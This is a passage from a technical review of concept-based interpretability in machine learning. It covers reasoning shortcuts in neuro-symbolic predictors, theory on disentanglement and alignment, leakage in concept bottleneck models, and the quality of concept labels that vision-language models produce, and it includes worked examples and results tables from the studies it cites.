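| Architectural separation | Confusing one object's concepts with another's | Misreading a concept the same way in every object | Locating each object in the input |

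Training on a second task can rule out wrong assignments, but how many it rules out depends on the task. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues considers a digit reader that trains only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Sixty assignments of values to the four digits fit these sums. If the network must also say whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 remain. If it must instead give the product as well as the sum, four remain, because swapping 4 with 5 or 2 with 3 changes neither result. Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and product leave only the intended assignment, but it takes the comparison as well to rule out the other three.

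Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. But if the network processes the whole input at once, a correct prediction for one labelled combination does not guarantee a correct prediction for another, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Processing objects separately lets a label for one image of a 4 apply to every pair that contains a 4. A variant that requires less labelling uses a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes and classifies new inputs by their similarity to the prototypes. This works only if images of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's representation.

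Reconstruction can't distinguish between two assignments that both keep all concepts separate, because the network that redraws the input can learn to draw a 5 whenever the concept is 4. In the three-bit task, reconstruction reduces the number of fitting assignments from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. It is also impractical for driving scenes, where redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background.

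Architectural separation worked perfectly when the data included every combination, but not with the 16 pairs. It also requires input made up of separate objects. For driving scenes, a developer would first need an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

Developers can sometimes edit the rule instead. Adding that a light can't be red and green at once makes it harder for the model to confuse red lights with pedestrians, as long as some scenes contain both a pedestrian and a green light. Developers can't make a similar edit for addition, because the rule is already complete.

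Renaming a network's learned concepts after training works if the network has only shuffled the names, for example by always reading 4 as 8 and 8 as 4. But renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged, as in the shortcut that reads both 0 and 2 as 1.

### Making the model uncertain

Even if shortcuts remain, a model can at least assign low confidence to the concepts that the training data don't determine. In the driving example, the training labels can't distinguish red lights from pedestrians, so a well-calibrated model would be unsure about both and confident about green lights. In practice, neuro-symbolic predictors tend to be confident about all three.

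Part of the reason is that most of these systems predict each concept independently. Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian, and the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 50% each. Under independence, the probability that neither is present is 25%, so the rule gives "go" that probability. Training penalises this because the correct action is "stop". The network can remove the penalty by becoming certain of either concept, even the wrong one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) credits van Krieken and colleagues (2025) with showing that this independence assumption prevents models from representing such uncertainty correctly.

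One solution is to train several models and average their concept predictions. If half of them classify every pedestrian as a red light and the other half classify every red light as a pedestrian, the average for either scene is 50% for each concept, though every model still predicts "stop" with certainty. The models all make the same prediction for green lights, so confidence in that concept stays high. Two recent methods, BEARS and NeSyDM, use this kind of uncertainty, and neither needs concept labels.

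Disagreement between accurate models is good evidence of a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut. The average across the models doesn't correct any concept, but people can use it to decide which concepts to distrust and which to label first.

### Checking the rule before training

Takemura and colleagues test for shortcuts without training a network. They treat the network's outputs as unknowns and the training sums or rules as constraints, as in the equations above. A logic solver then searches for an assignment, other than the intended one, that satisfies every constraint. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of this kind.

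A simpler test would check whether swapping two concepts breaks the constraints. If each output has its own concept, every task without shortcuts passes this test, but so do some tasks with shortcuts. Suppose three outputs have the intended values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the one before, with 0 counted as one more than 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, so the task passes the test even though the second and third assignments are shortcuts.

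The search also shows how many concept labels are needed to identify the correct assignment. In the circular example, one is enough. In another example, four outputs must each take a different value from 0 to 3, with the first and last adding up to 3 and the middle two adding up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Labelling the first output as 0 leaves two, and a label for either middle output then identifies the correct one.

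Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every task unless P = NP. But on the eight benchmark tasks, the search, which stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts, took about half a second or less. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if every output must have a different concept |
|---|---|---|---|
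| Two bits, same or different | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Digits 0 to 4, four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Shapes in 3D scenes (CLE4EVR) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Shapes in patterns (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The large counts are probably too high for the full datasets. For the tasks without digits, the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples, and more examples could rule out more assignments. They also simplified the Kandinsky task.

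The researchers then removed the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The task with even and odd digits needed two outputs fixed, which agrees with the calculation that labels for 4 and 9 are enough. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its outputs fixed, so every concept had to be specified individually. On SDD-OIA, a synthetic driving task that also has 21 outputs, the method hadn't succeeded after 100 rounds. The researchers attribute this to weak constraints, but fixing all 21 outputs should leave only one assignment however weak the constraints are, so the cause may be in the implementation.

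## Shapes with known factors: what a guarantee of alignment requires

Correct labels and a correct rule can't guarantee correct concepts, as the digit and driving networks showed. To find out what can, researchers use images whose contents they control. The dSprites dataset, for example, consists of small black-and-white pictures, each showing one flat shape. Five factors determine each picture: shape (3 options), size (6), rotation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). The dataset contains all 737,280 combinations, so researchers can change one factor, hold the others fixed and see which learned variables respond.

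### Disentangled variables

A representation is disentangled if each learned variable depends on at most one factor. Moving a square to the right may change a variable that responds to position, but not one that responds to size. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such variables from images alone, and that people could name them afterwards.

The usual tool is a variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, redraws the image from that list. Training penalises poor redrawings and penalises the numbers for departing from a simple distribution, usually independent normal variables. Most methods strengthen or modify this second penalty to try to make each number correspond to one factor.

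*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that images alone can't guarantee alignment. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

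A rotation shows why. Let z₁ be a shape's size and z₂ its horizontal position, both independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent, so u has the same distribution as z. A decoder that first reverses the rotation will draw the same images from u with the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from any number of images whether a network should learn z or u. But if the shape grows by one unit without moving, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71.

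The theorem also covers distributions that change shape when rotated, such as uniform ones. We can convert each factor's percentile to a normal value, rotate, and convert back. A shape at the 84th percentile for both size and position then gets new values at the 92nd and 50th percentiles. Moving only its position to the median changes both new values, to the 76th and 24th percentiles.

A particular network might still tend to learn the disentangled solution, for instance because the rotated decoder is harder to learn. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point.

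The researchers also found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Settings that had scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice 81% of the time on that dataset, but only 59% on another. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

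### What alignment adds

Even a perfectly disentangled variable can be hard to understand. It might depend only on size but have the same value for small and large shapes. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, therefore define alignment more strictly. Let G be the factors and M the learned variables meant for people to read. Each learned variable must have the form

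M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) picks out one factor that the person understands and N_j is independent noise. The definition has two conditions:

- **One factor each.** As long as G_π(j) is fixed, M_j stays the same when any other factor changes. Every factor the person understands must also have at least one learned variable.
- **A simple map.** As the factor increases, the average value of M_j always rises or always falls.

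The researchers prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is strictly stronger. The following maps show the difference for a size s and a position p, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Learned variables | One factor each? | Always rising or falling? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ = 10p + 3, M₂ = −s³ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M₁ = (s − 0.5)², M₂ = p | Yes | No, M₁ falls and then rises | No |
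| M₁ = s + p, M₂ = s − p | No | – | No |

Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with one knob for each factor and a display of the learned variables. With the first map, turning up the size knob lowers M₂ and doesn't change M₁, so the person can work out that M₂ is size on a reversed scale. With the second map, sizes of 0.3 and 0.7 both give M₁ = 0.04, so M₁ can't distinguish them. With the third, M₁ = 1 could mean a large shape on the left or a small one on the right. The digit shortcut that reads 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 0 and 1 fails for the same reason as the second map, since it reads both 0 and 2 as 1.

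Alignment makes it possible to name the variables correctly but doesn't provide the names. In the first map, anyone who assumes that the variables are in the order "size, position" will misname both. People need some annotated examples to avoid this mistake.

The definition also depends on the person. A colour-blind observer may not be able to tell apart two wavelengths that both affect the image. Most people can judge an apple's redness but know nothing about the biological processes that ripened it. The learned variables must match the person's concepts, which may differ from the factors that generated the image.

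### Leakage as a failure to separate factors

Marconato and colleagues use the same framework to explain leakage. Suppose a network learns shape and size from complete labels, and a head then has to predict whether the shape is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. If the concept variables contain only shape and size, the head can do no better than chance. They measure leakage as

Λ = (best average log-likelihood using the concept variables) − (best without them).

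They calculate this after setting the position independently of shape and size. If most large shapes were on the right, a variable that encoded only size would also help predict the position. When the image fully determines the concept variables, Λ equals the mutual information between those variables and the label. This matches the earlier definition of leakage because the true concepts here carry no information about the label.

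The researchers prove that Λ is zero if the concept variables contain nothing about the unintended factors, so aligned variables can't leak. They also claim the converse, that the variables contain nothing about those factors if Λ is zero, but this is wrong. For example, if the label depends only on horizontal position and the size variable also stores an independent vertical position, Λ is zero even though the size variable is impure.

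Almudévar and colleagues found both kinds of impurity in concept bottleneck models. They used 3dshapes and MPI3D, a dataset of objects held by a robot arm, and left some factors without concept labels. Concept accuracy was 100% on both datasets, but the concept layer also reduced uncertainty about the unlabelled factors. For those that affected the task label, the reduction was 28% on MPI3D and 18% on 3dshapes. For a factor that had no effect on the task label, it was 7% on MPI3D and 21% on 3dshapes.

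Their penalty on extra information, which pulls each unit towards a fixed value for its concept, removed the irrelevant factor completely even at its weakest setting. Label accuracy was still 93% on MPI3D and 100% on 3dshapes. The strongest setting also removed the relevant factors, and accuracy fell to 25% and 30%. Removing irrelevant information thus reduced accuracy little or not at all, but the models needed the relevant factors because the named concepts carried little information about the label.

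### When human concepts are related

Concepts can be correlated without violating the definition. If most large shapes in a collection are on the right, changing a shape's size still doesn't move it. But a network trained only on this collection may confuse the two factors, as happened with the torus and the icosphere.

When one concept causes another, however, changing the first also changes the second. Heating a piece of metal, for example, changes its colour. In an aligned representation, the colour variable should therefore change when the metal heats up, but the temperature variable should not change when the metal is painted. Marconato and colleagues show that this happens if each learned variable follows its own concept, because the images already show the effect of heat on colour.

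They also allow one block of variables to represent one block of concepts. For example, a network might encode a position as distance and angle instead of horizontal and vertical coordinates. Mixing within a block is acceptable if the person can follow the transformation, and only user studies can show whether they can. A block that combined nose shape with sky colour would probably fail.

Causal links between factors create a problem for interventions inside the network. If a user raises the network's temperature variable for a piece of metal, the colour variable doesn't change unless the network itself links the two. Without that link, the head receives a combination that heating would never produce, hot metal with the colour of cold metal.

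### GlanceNets

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues built a model around these ideas, a variational autoencoder whose learned variables form two groups. The head uses only the first group, which should match the named concepts, while the decoder uses both groups to redraw the image. The second group can hold details that have no concept label. Training rewards redrawing the image well and predicting the correct label, and it penalises mismatches between the first group and the concept labels, which may exist for only some images.

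Each class also has a prototype, the centre of the region where its training images lie. The model rejects an image as unfamiliar if it is too far from every prototype or if the decoder redraws it too badly. The researchers set the limits so that 95% of the training images passed.

GlanceNets had higher alignment scores than ordinary concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The comparisons used concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. The difference was as large as 15 percentage points on dSprites, and label accuracy was similar. The score measures alignment indirectly, by how few learned variables a linear formula needs to predict each factor.

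On dSprites and MPI3D, labelling 1% of the images was enough for high alignment in both models. For dSprites, that is still about 5,900 labelled images. On CelebA, neither model aligned well with 1%, and alignment improved as the researchers added labels.

To test for leakage, they trained on shapes near the centre of the picture, then measured how accurately the head predicted a label that depended only on position for shapes far from the centre. Their leakage score is twice the distance between that accuracy and 50%.

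| Model | Leakage score | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 80% | 90% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 98% | 99% |
| GlanceNet | Close to 0% | About 50% |

On the digit parity task, the full model's score was about 2%, compared with 28% for the concept bottleneck model and 30% without rejection.

These results show that the rejection step prevents leakage from affecting the label, but not that the concept variables are pure. The model gives rejected images a random label, and it rejected nearly all of the test shapes and about 85% of the test digits. With rejection switched off, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as the ordinary model despite their better alignment scores. Rejection helps with unfamiliar images, but it can't prevent leakage on familiar ones, such as the knee X-rays.

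### How many labels are enough

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) divides the problem into two steps. In the first, a network learns variables without concept labels but with other information, such as the order of video frames, which allows such methods to avoid the impossibility theorem. Under suitable assumptions, the factors are then identifiable, meaning that any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same variables, except for their order and a separate transformation of each one.

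The second step uses labels to find which variable belongs to which concept. For each concept, the researchers fit a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that favours using few of them. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight.

They prove that the matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labelled examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8pL) + 8L) / E², where L = ln(d/δ).

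Here d is the number of concepts, p is the number of features computed from each variable, and σ is the noise in the labels. E is the allowed error in the regression weights and must be at most half the size of the true weights. The constant c is larger when the variables may be more strongly correlated.

For example, with ten concepts, a 5% chance of error, one feature per variable, true weights of 1, noise of 0.1 and correlations of at most 0.036, the formula gives about 2,500 examples. With 1,000 concepts it gives about 4,500, because n grows only with the logarithm of d. But each example needs a label for every concept, so the total number of annotations rises about 180-fold.

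In experiments, far fewer labels were often enough. The next table shows results with linear regression for rendered 3D objects and for simulated time series with ten factors. Each cell gives the share of wrongly matched variables, followed by R², the share of a factor's variance that its matched variable explains.

| Data and first-step method | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
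|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 34% / 0.16 | 3% / 0.38 | 0% / 0.43 | 0% / 0.44 |
| 3D objects, iVAE | 24% / 0.14 | 0% / 0.43 | 0% / 0.47 | 0% / 0.48 |
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 0% / 0.72 | 0% / 0.77 | 0% / 0.77 | 0% / 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | 41% / 0.14 | 20% / 0.25 | 2% / 0.27 | 0% / 0.28 |

With enough labels, every variable gets the right name, but R² stops rising well below 1. Part of the shortfall on the 3D objects comes from the linear regression, since a neural network raised R² to 0.65 and 0.74 with 10,000 labels. The remaining shortfall suggests that the first step didn't recover the factors perfectly, although the proof assumes it does, and more labels in the second step can't fix that.

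### Definitions based on symmetry

Another line of work defines interpretability by whether a person can predict what a model will do. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) compare two routes from an input to an answer. In the first, the model computes its answer and someone translates it into human terms. In the second, someone translates the input into human terms and the person works out the answer from the translation. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes always give the same result, a property the researchers call inference equivariance.

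Testing every possible input is impossible even for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of them. Testing becomes practical only if a few concepts contain everything relevant to the label, since ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have 1,024 combinations.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, add three conditions. The model should keep only the information the task needs, its concepts should mean what the person's concepts mean, and it should calculate in a way the person can follow. For the second condition, they treat a concept as a set of words together with the objects those words describe. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words describe the same objects, while translating it as "un", the French for "one", is not.

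They write that concept bottleneck models meet the condition on meaning by construction, because they use the person's own concepts. This claim is too strong, since a unit can have the right name and still respond to different objects. The two-route test would also detect the leak in the coin-flip table. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 both translate as "present", so the person would predict the same label for both, while the model gives different labels.

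The 2026 paper is a position paper without experiments, and it calls for systematic validation of its principles. Its conditions describe what to check in a finished model but don't guarantee that training will produce a model that meets them.

### Assumptions that real images violate

Many of the proofs assume that an image determines its factors, but a photograph of a bird with hidden legs doesn't determine what the legs look like. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) notes that some earlier guarantees require that objects never block one another, or that each object contributes separately to the image. Its own guarantee instead requires enough diversity between classes. That condition would be hard to meet with species that always share the same pairs of traits.

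The proof by Fokkema and colleagues also requires correlations between different learned variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Traits such as a yellow belly and yellow underparts are far more strongly correlated. In experiments, however, the method tolerated higher correlations than the proof allows. Concept lists for photographs can be incomplete too, as CelebA's is for faces.

Another common assumption is that the factors produce the image without noise, or with only additive noise. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested this with a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They controlled all five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. One method used 60,000 images, including sets in which they had shifted one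 factor at a time. The variables it learned had an average correlation with the true factors of 0.89 on noise-free simulated images, but only 0.29 on real images.

The researchers attribute the drop to noise from the flickering light and the camera sensor. The strength of this noise partly depends on the filter angles. An ordinary network trained with labels reliably recovered all five factors, so the real images contained the necessary information.

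Similar failures can occur in realistic simulations. *CausalVerse* (2025) tested methods on simulated physical scenes that didn't meet all their assumptions. For two of the methods, the learned variables together predicted the factors well, with an average R² of 0.91 and 0.97. But the average correlation between individual variables and factors was only 0.58 and 0.43, compared with 0.99 for a network trained with labels. One of the two methods was designed to recover only groups of factors, so its low score is less surprising.

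A penalty on extra information is also less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the learned representation reduced uncertainty about unlabelled attributes by 18.5% on average. The strongest penalty that Almudévar and colleagues tried lowered this figure only to 17.6%, whereas the same setting lowered it from 28.1% to zero on MPI3D.

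## Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Even Fokkema and colleagues' guarantee requires some labelled examples of every concept, and most image collections have none. The number of answers needed grows with the number of images and the number of concepts. Workers gave nearly 3.7 million answers for the bird photographs. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has more than 1.2 million training images, so a list with one concept per class would need over a billion answers. Only specialists can give the answers for medical images.

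Many developers now use other models instead of human annotators. A large language model generates the list of concepts, and a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, identifies which images show them. Oikarinen and colleagues called their 2023 version a "label-free" concept bottleneck model because it needs no human concept labels, though it still needs labels for the final task.

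### From class names to concept scores

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The language model receives each class name and lists properties that help to recognise the class.
2. **Filter.** A program removes names that are too long, too close to a class name or nearly identical to another name.
3. **Score.** CLIP, the most common vision-language model for this purpose, turns an image into a list of numbers z, its embedding, and turns each concept name into a list t_j of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, (t_j · z) / (‖t_j‖ ‖z‖).
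4. **Train the detector.** A network learns to reproduce these scores from the image.
5. **Train the head.** A linear layer learns to predict the label from the detector's scores, usually with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a current version of the first two steps. It prompts the language model six times per class, for example to name the things most commonly seen around the class. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this gives about 26 names per class, and filtering leaves about 17.

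Filters miss some unsuitable concept names. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists examples from published vocabularies for the bird photographs, including "a trackpad or mouse", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice". CLIP still assigns every photograph a score for each of these names, because it can compare any text with any image.

### Comparing the substitutes with human labels

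The same study, by Debole and colleagues, tested how good such concepts are. To make a comparison with human labels possible, the researchers skipped the proposal step and gave every method the names of the human-labelled concepts. They used three datasets:

- **3dshapes:** 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes. The label is whether the image contains a red pill-shaped object.
- **CelebA:** 39 concepts for celebrity faces, such as "goatee". The label is the person's gender.
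- **Birds:** the usual 112 concepts and 200 species.

Two of the methods use CLIP. LaBo, from 2023, passes CLIP's scores straight to the head, while the label-free model trains a detector on them. A third method, VLG-CBM, gets yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that searches an image for a described object and draws a box around it. The simple baseline was to ask LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model that accepts images, whether each concept was present. The reference was an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the human labels.

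They measured leakage with a new score called LEAK. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the final label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to the number of concepts k, it trains one linear classifier on the human labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's, and

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k · Z),

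where Z is 1 minus the first classifier's average F1 score. Suppose there are three concepts, and human labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 while the model's scores give 0.8 each time. The positive gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, Z is 1/3, and LEAK is 0.5. In a check on simulated data, LEAK was about 0.02 for random scores and 0.96 for scores that mostly encoded the label. A model that predicts labels badly will tend to have a low LEAK whatever its units contain.

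The study says it measures concept quality with the AUC used earlier, for which chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. But one model averaged 0.17 over the 42 shape concepts, which would mean it systematically scored images without a concept above images with it. The figures make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, for which a perfect score is also 1 but chance is about the share of images that have the concept. Every 3dshapes image has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts, so chance would average about 0.12.

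Each cell in this table gives the label F1 score, the concept quality and LEAK.

| Source of concept labels | 3dshapes | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CLIP, no detector (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP, with detector (label-free) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
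| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |

Label accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality here. On the CelebA faces, the label-free model predicted gender better than the model trained on human labels, but its concepts were much worse. On the birds, it predicted species better than VLG-CBM, but VLG-CBM's concepts were far better. Across the trained models, higher label scores went with better concepts on 3dshapes but worse concepts on CelebA.

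The two CLIP methods learned equally poor concepts on the bird dataset, but they scored 0.68 and 0.27 at predicting the species. The researchers attribute the difference to the starting network. All the methods except LaBo started with a network already trained to recognise the same 200 species, so its features encoded the species regardless of the concept labels.

The study also measured disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means a unit is equally informative about every human concept, and 1 means it is informative about only one. The human-labelled model scored 0.74 or more on every dataset. The others scored below 0.4, except for VLG-CBM on the birds, which scored 0.60.

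De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, also found that label-free concepts matched human-labelled ones poorly. On pairs of handwritten digits, they gave CLIP captions such as "this image contains the digit 4", and the resulting concepts had an F1 score of 0.50. Their own model, which received no concept labels, reached 0.81. But its units had no names, so they needed the human labels to find out which unit matched which digit.

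### Inherited errors and added errors

A concept unit may be bad because its training labels were wrong or because it failed to learn them well. Debole and colleagues make it possible to separate these causes by reporting concept quality for both the labelling models' answers and the detectors trained on those answers. The human labels score 1 by definition.

| Source of concept labels | 3dshapes: labels → detector | CelebA: labels → detector | Birds: labels → detector |
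|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 → 0.99 | 1 → 0.75 | 1 → 0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.56 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.43 |

With CLIP, nearly all of the detector's error comes from the labels. With Grounding DINO on the birds, most of the error comes from training, which adds 0.19, while labelling adds only 0.02. Training on human labels adds 0.09 on the same photographs. The comparison is rough because Grounding DINO and LLaVA give yes-or-no answers and a detector gives graded scores.

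Grounding DINO's near-perfect result on the birds is suspicious. Its "present" labels had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, which implies that it agreed with the human labels on well over 90% of all image–concept pairs. The human labels are the species-wide lists, and the workers' own answers for each photograph agree with those lists on only about 82% of pairs. A labelling model that relied only on what is visible in the photograph should agree with them less often than Grounding DINO did. Information about the species probably entered the labelling somewhere. For example, the study's template for LLaVA's questions has a slot for the image's class name.

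The researchers suspect that the labelling models did so badly on 3dshapes because its computer-generated scenes are unlike the images the models were trained on. All the labelling models are small or old by late-2026 standards. Stronger ones would probably make fewer labelling mistakes, but would not remove the errors that training adds.

Leakage is harder to attribute. The detectors finish training before the head starts, so the head's error can't have pushed gender into the concept units. LLaVA may have based its "wearing lipstick" labels partly on whether the person looked like a woman, so that the labels already contained the leak. Or the detector's scores may carry gender by accident, as the digit scores carried parity. The study computed LEAK only for the trained models, so its results can't show which explanation is correct.

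### Label accuracy with meaningless names

The published versions of these models classify more birds correctly than the versions in this comparison. They also use far longer concept lists, with 370 names for the label-free model, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo, instead of the 112 used here. The researchers suspect that a longer list simply lets through more information about the label.

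*Concept Flow Models* runs a direct test by replacing the concept names with phrases of one to five random English words. It scores images against these phrases with CLIP and trains a linear head as usual. The next table compares the result with real names and with a classifier that uses CLIP's embedding directly. The last two columns are for the tree-shaped model described below.

| Dataset and number of names | Direct classifier | Random phrases | Real names (LaBo) | Tree, random phrases | Tree, real names |
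|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60 | 94.6% | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| Birds, 400 | 71.7% | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet-1K, 1,000 | 73.0% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

Using real names instead of nonsense does not measurably improve accuracy on ImageNet-1K, but it adds 13 percentage points on the bird photographs. Even with nonsense, accuracy on the birds is above 50%, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 species.

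As with the meaningless digit concepts, the scores work like coordinates, here of the image's embedding. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), and two meaningless phrases point in the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the image vector's length, the scores are

s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂.

The head can recover the embedding exactly, because z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = (s₂ − 0.6s₁)/0.8. Any linear classifier of z is therefore also a linear classifier of the scores. This requires only that the two phrases' embeddings are not parallel.

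The CLIP version in these experiments has embeddings of 512 numbers, so 512 phrases with independent directions preserve all the information in an embedding. This explains the ImageNet result, which used 1,000 phrases. Fewer are often enough, because separating ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, depends on only a few directions. On that dataset, accuracy rose from 63% with 8 random phrases to 90% with 64 and 93% with 512. More generally, the proposition mentioned with the digit experiments shows that the number of random concepts needed grows at most in proportion to the length of the embedding.

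The test shows that label accuracy is poor evidence that the names are right, but it doesn't show that the scores for real names are wrong. A perfect set of detectors could have the same label accuracy as the nonsense names. Accuracy is also not a reliable way to choose between lists. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that general, predefined lists give 2 to 3 points more accuracy than lists from a language model, and attributes this to false associations in the generated lists. That may be true, but a list can also gain 3 points by preserving more of the embedding.

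### Splitting the names across a tree

*Concept Flow Models* addresses this by letting each decision use only a few named concepts. The method builds a tree of classes, grouping those whose images have similar embeddings. For CIFAR-10, the first branching point separates animals from vehicles, and others separate the animals from each other. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts and its own linear layer, which gives a probability for each branch. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, apart from a learned adjustment for each class.

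Random phrases now have to preserve the embedding separately at each of the tree's m branching points, so by the proposition the tree needs about m times as many. In the experiments, a tree with four branching points did need about four times as many random phrases to match the ordinary model. With real names, the tree was as accurate as LaBo, and a CIFAR-10 prediction depended on about 7 names instead of 57.

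The paper measures the benefit of real names by the relative gain in accuracy when they replace random phrases. On CIFAR-10, this gain is 2% for LaBo and 20% for the tree, and nearly all of the difference comes from the tree's lower accuracy with random phrases. The comparison also favours the real names, because a regression on the class labels selected the most useful ones, while the random phrases had no such selection. On CIFAR-10, the tree's accuracy was 92% with selected names but 81% with real names picked at random, which is about 5 points above random phrases. On the birds, real names picked at random were about 10 points better than random phrases, and selection added another 8.

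The tree also doesn't correct CLIP's scores. For a weightlifter performing a "clean and jerk", one of the highest-scoring concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", presumably because of the word "clean". A correctly classified bowling scene scored highly for "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

### When two linear layers become one

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same problem in models with a trained detector. In the label-free model, the detector multiplies the image features z by a matrix W_c, and the head multiplies the result by a matrix W_f. The prediction is W_f W_c z, which equals Wz for the single matrix W = W_f W_c. With enough independent concepts, W can be any matrix, so the model is no more restricted than a classifier without concepts. (Tapli and colleagues call the concept layer mathematically redundant,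 but a short list would still limit W.)

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such models were more than 85% accurate with random strings like "hboxpfschan" and with terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law.

Their fix gives the detector two layers and sets negative values to zero between them, so that the matrices no longer merge. Irrelevant names then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. This is a clear improvement, but the model still reached roughly 60% accuracy with those names, when guessing would get 1%. A non-linear detector can still pass on information that its concepts don't name, as the experiment with random pixel weights showed for digits.

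The change also lowered accuracy with relevant names from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of that accuracy, reaching 85.6%, by training the head to imitate a classifier that uses the image features directly. The detector is already fixed at that point, so imitation can't add information to the concept scores, but it may teach the head to exploit information that has leaked into them. The researchers say these models still need checking for leakage.

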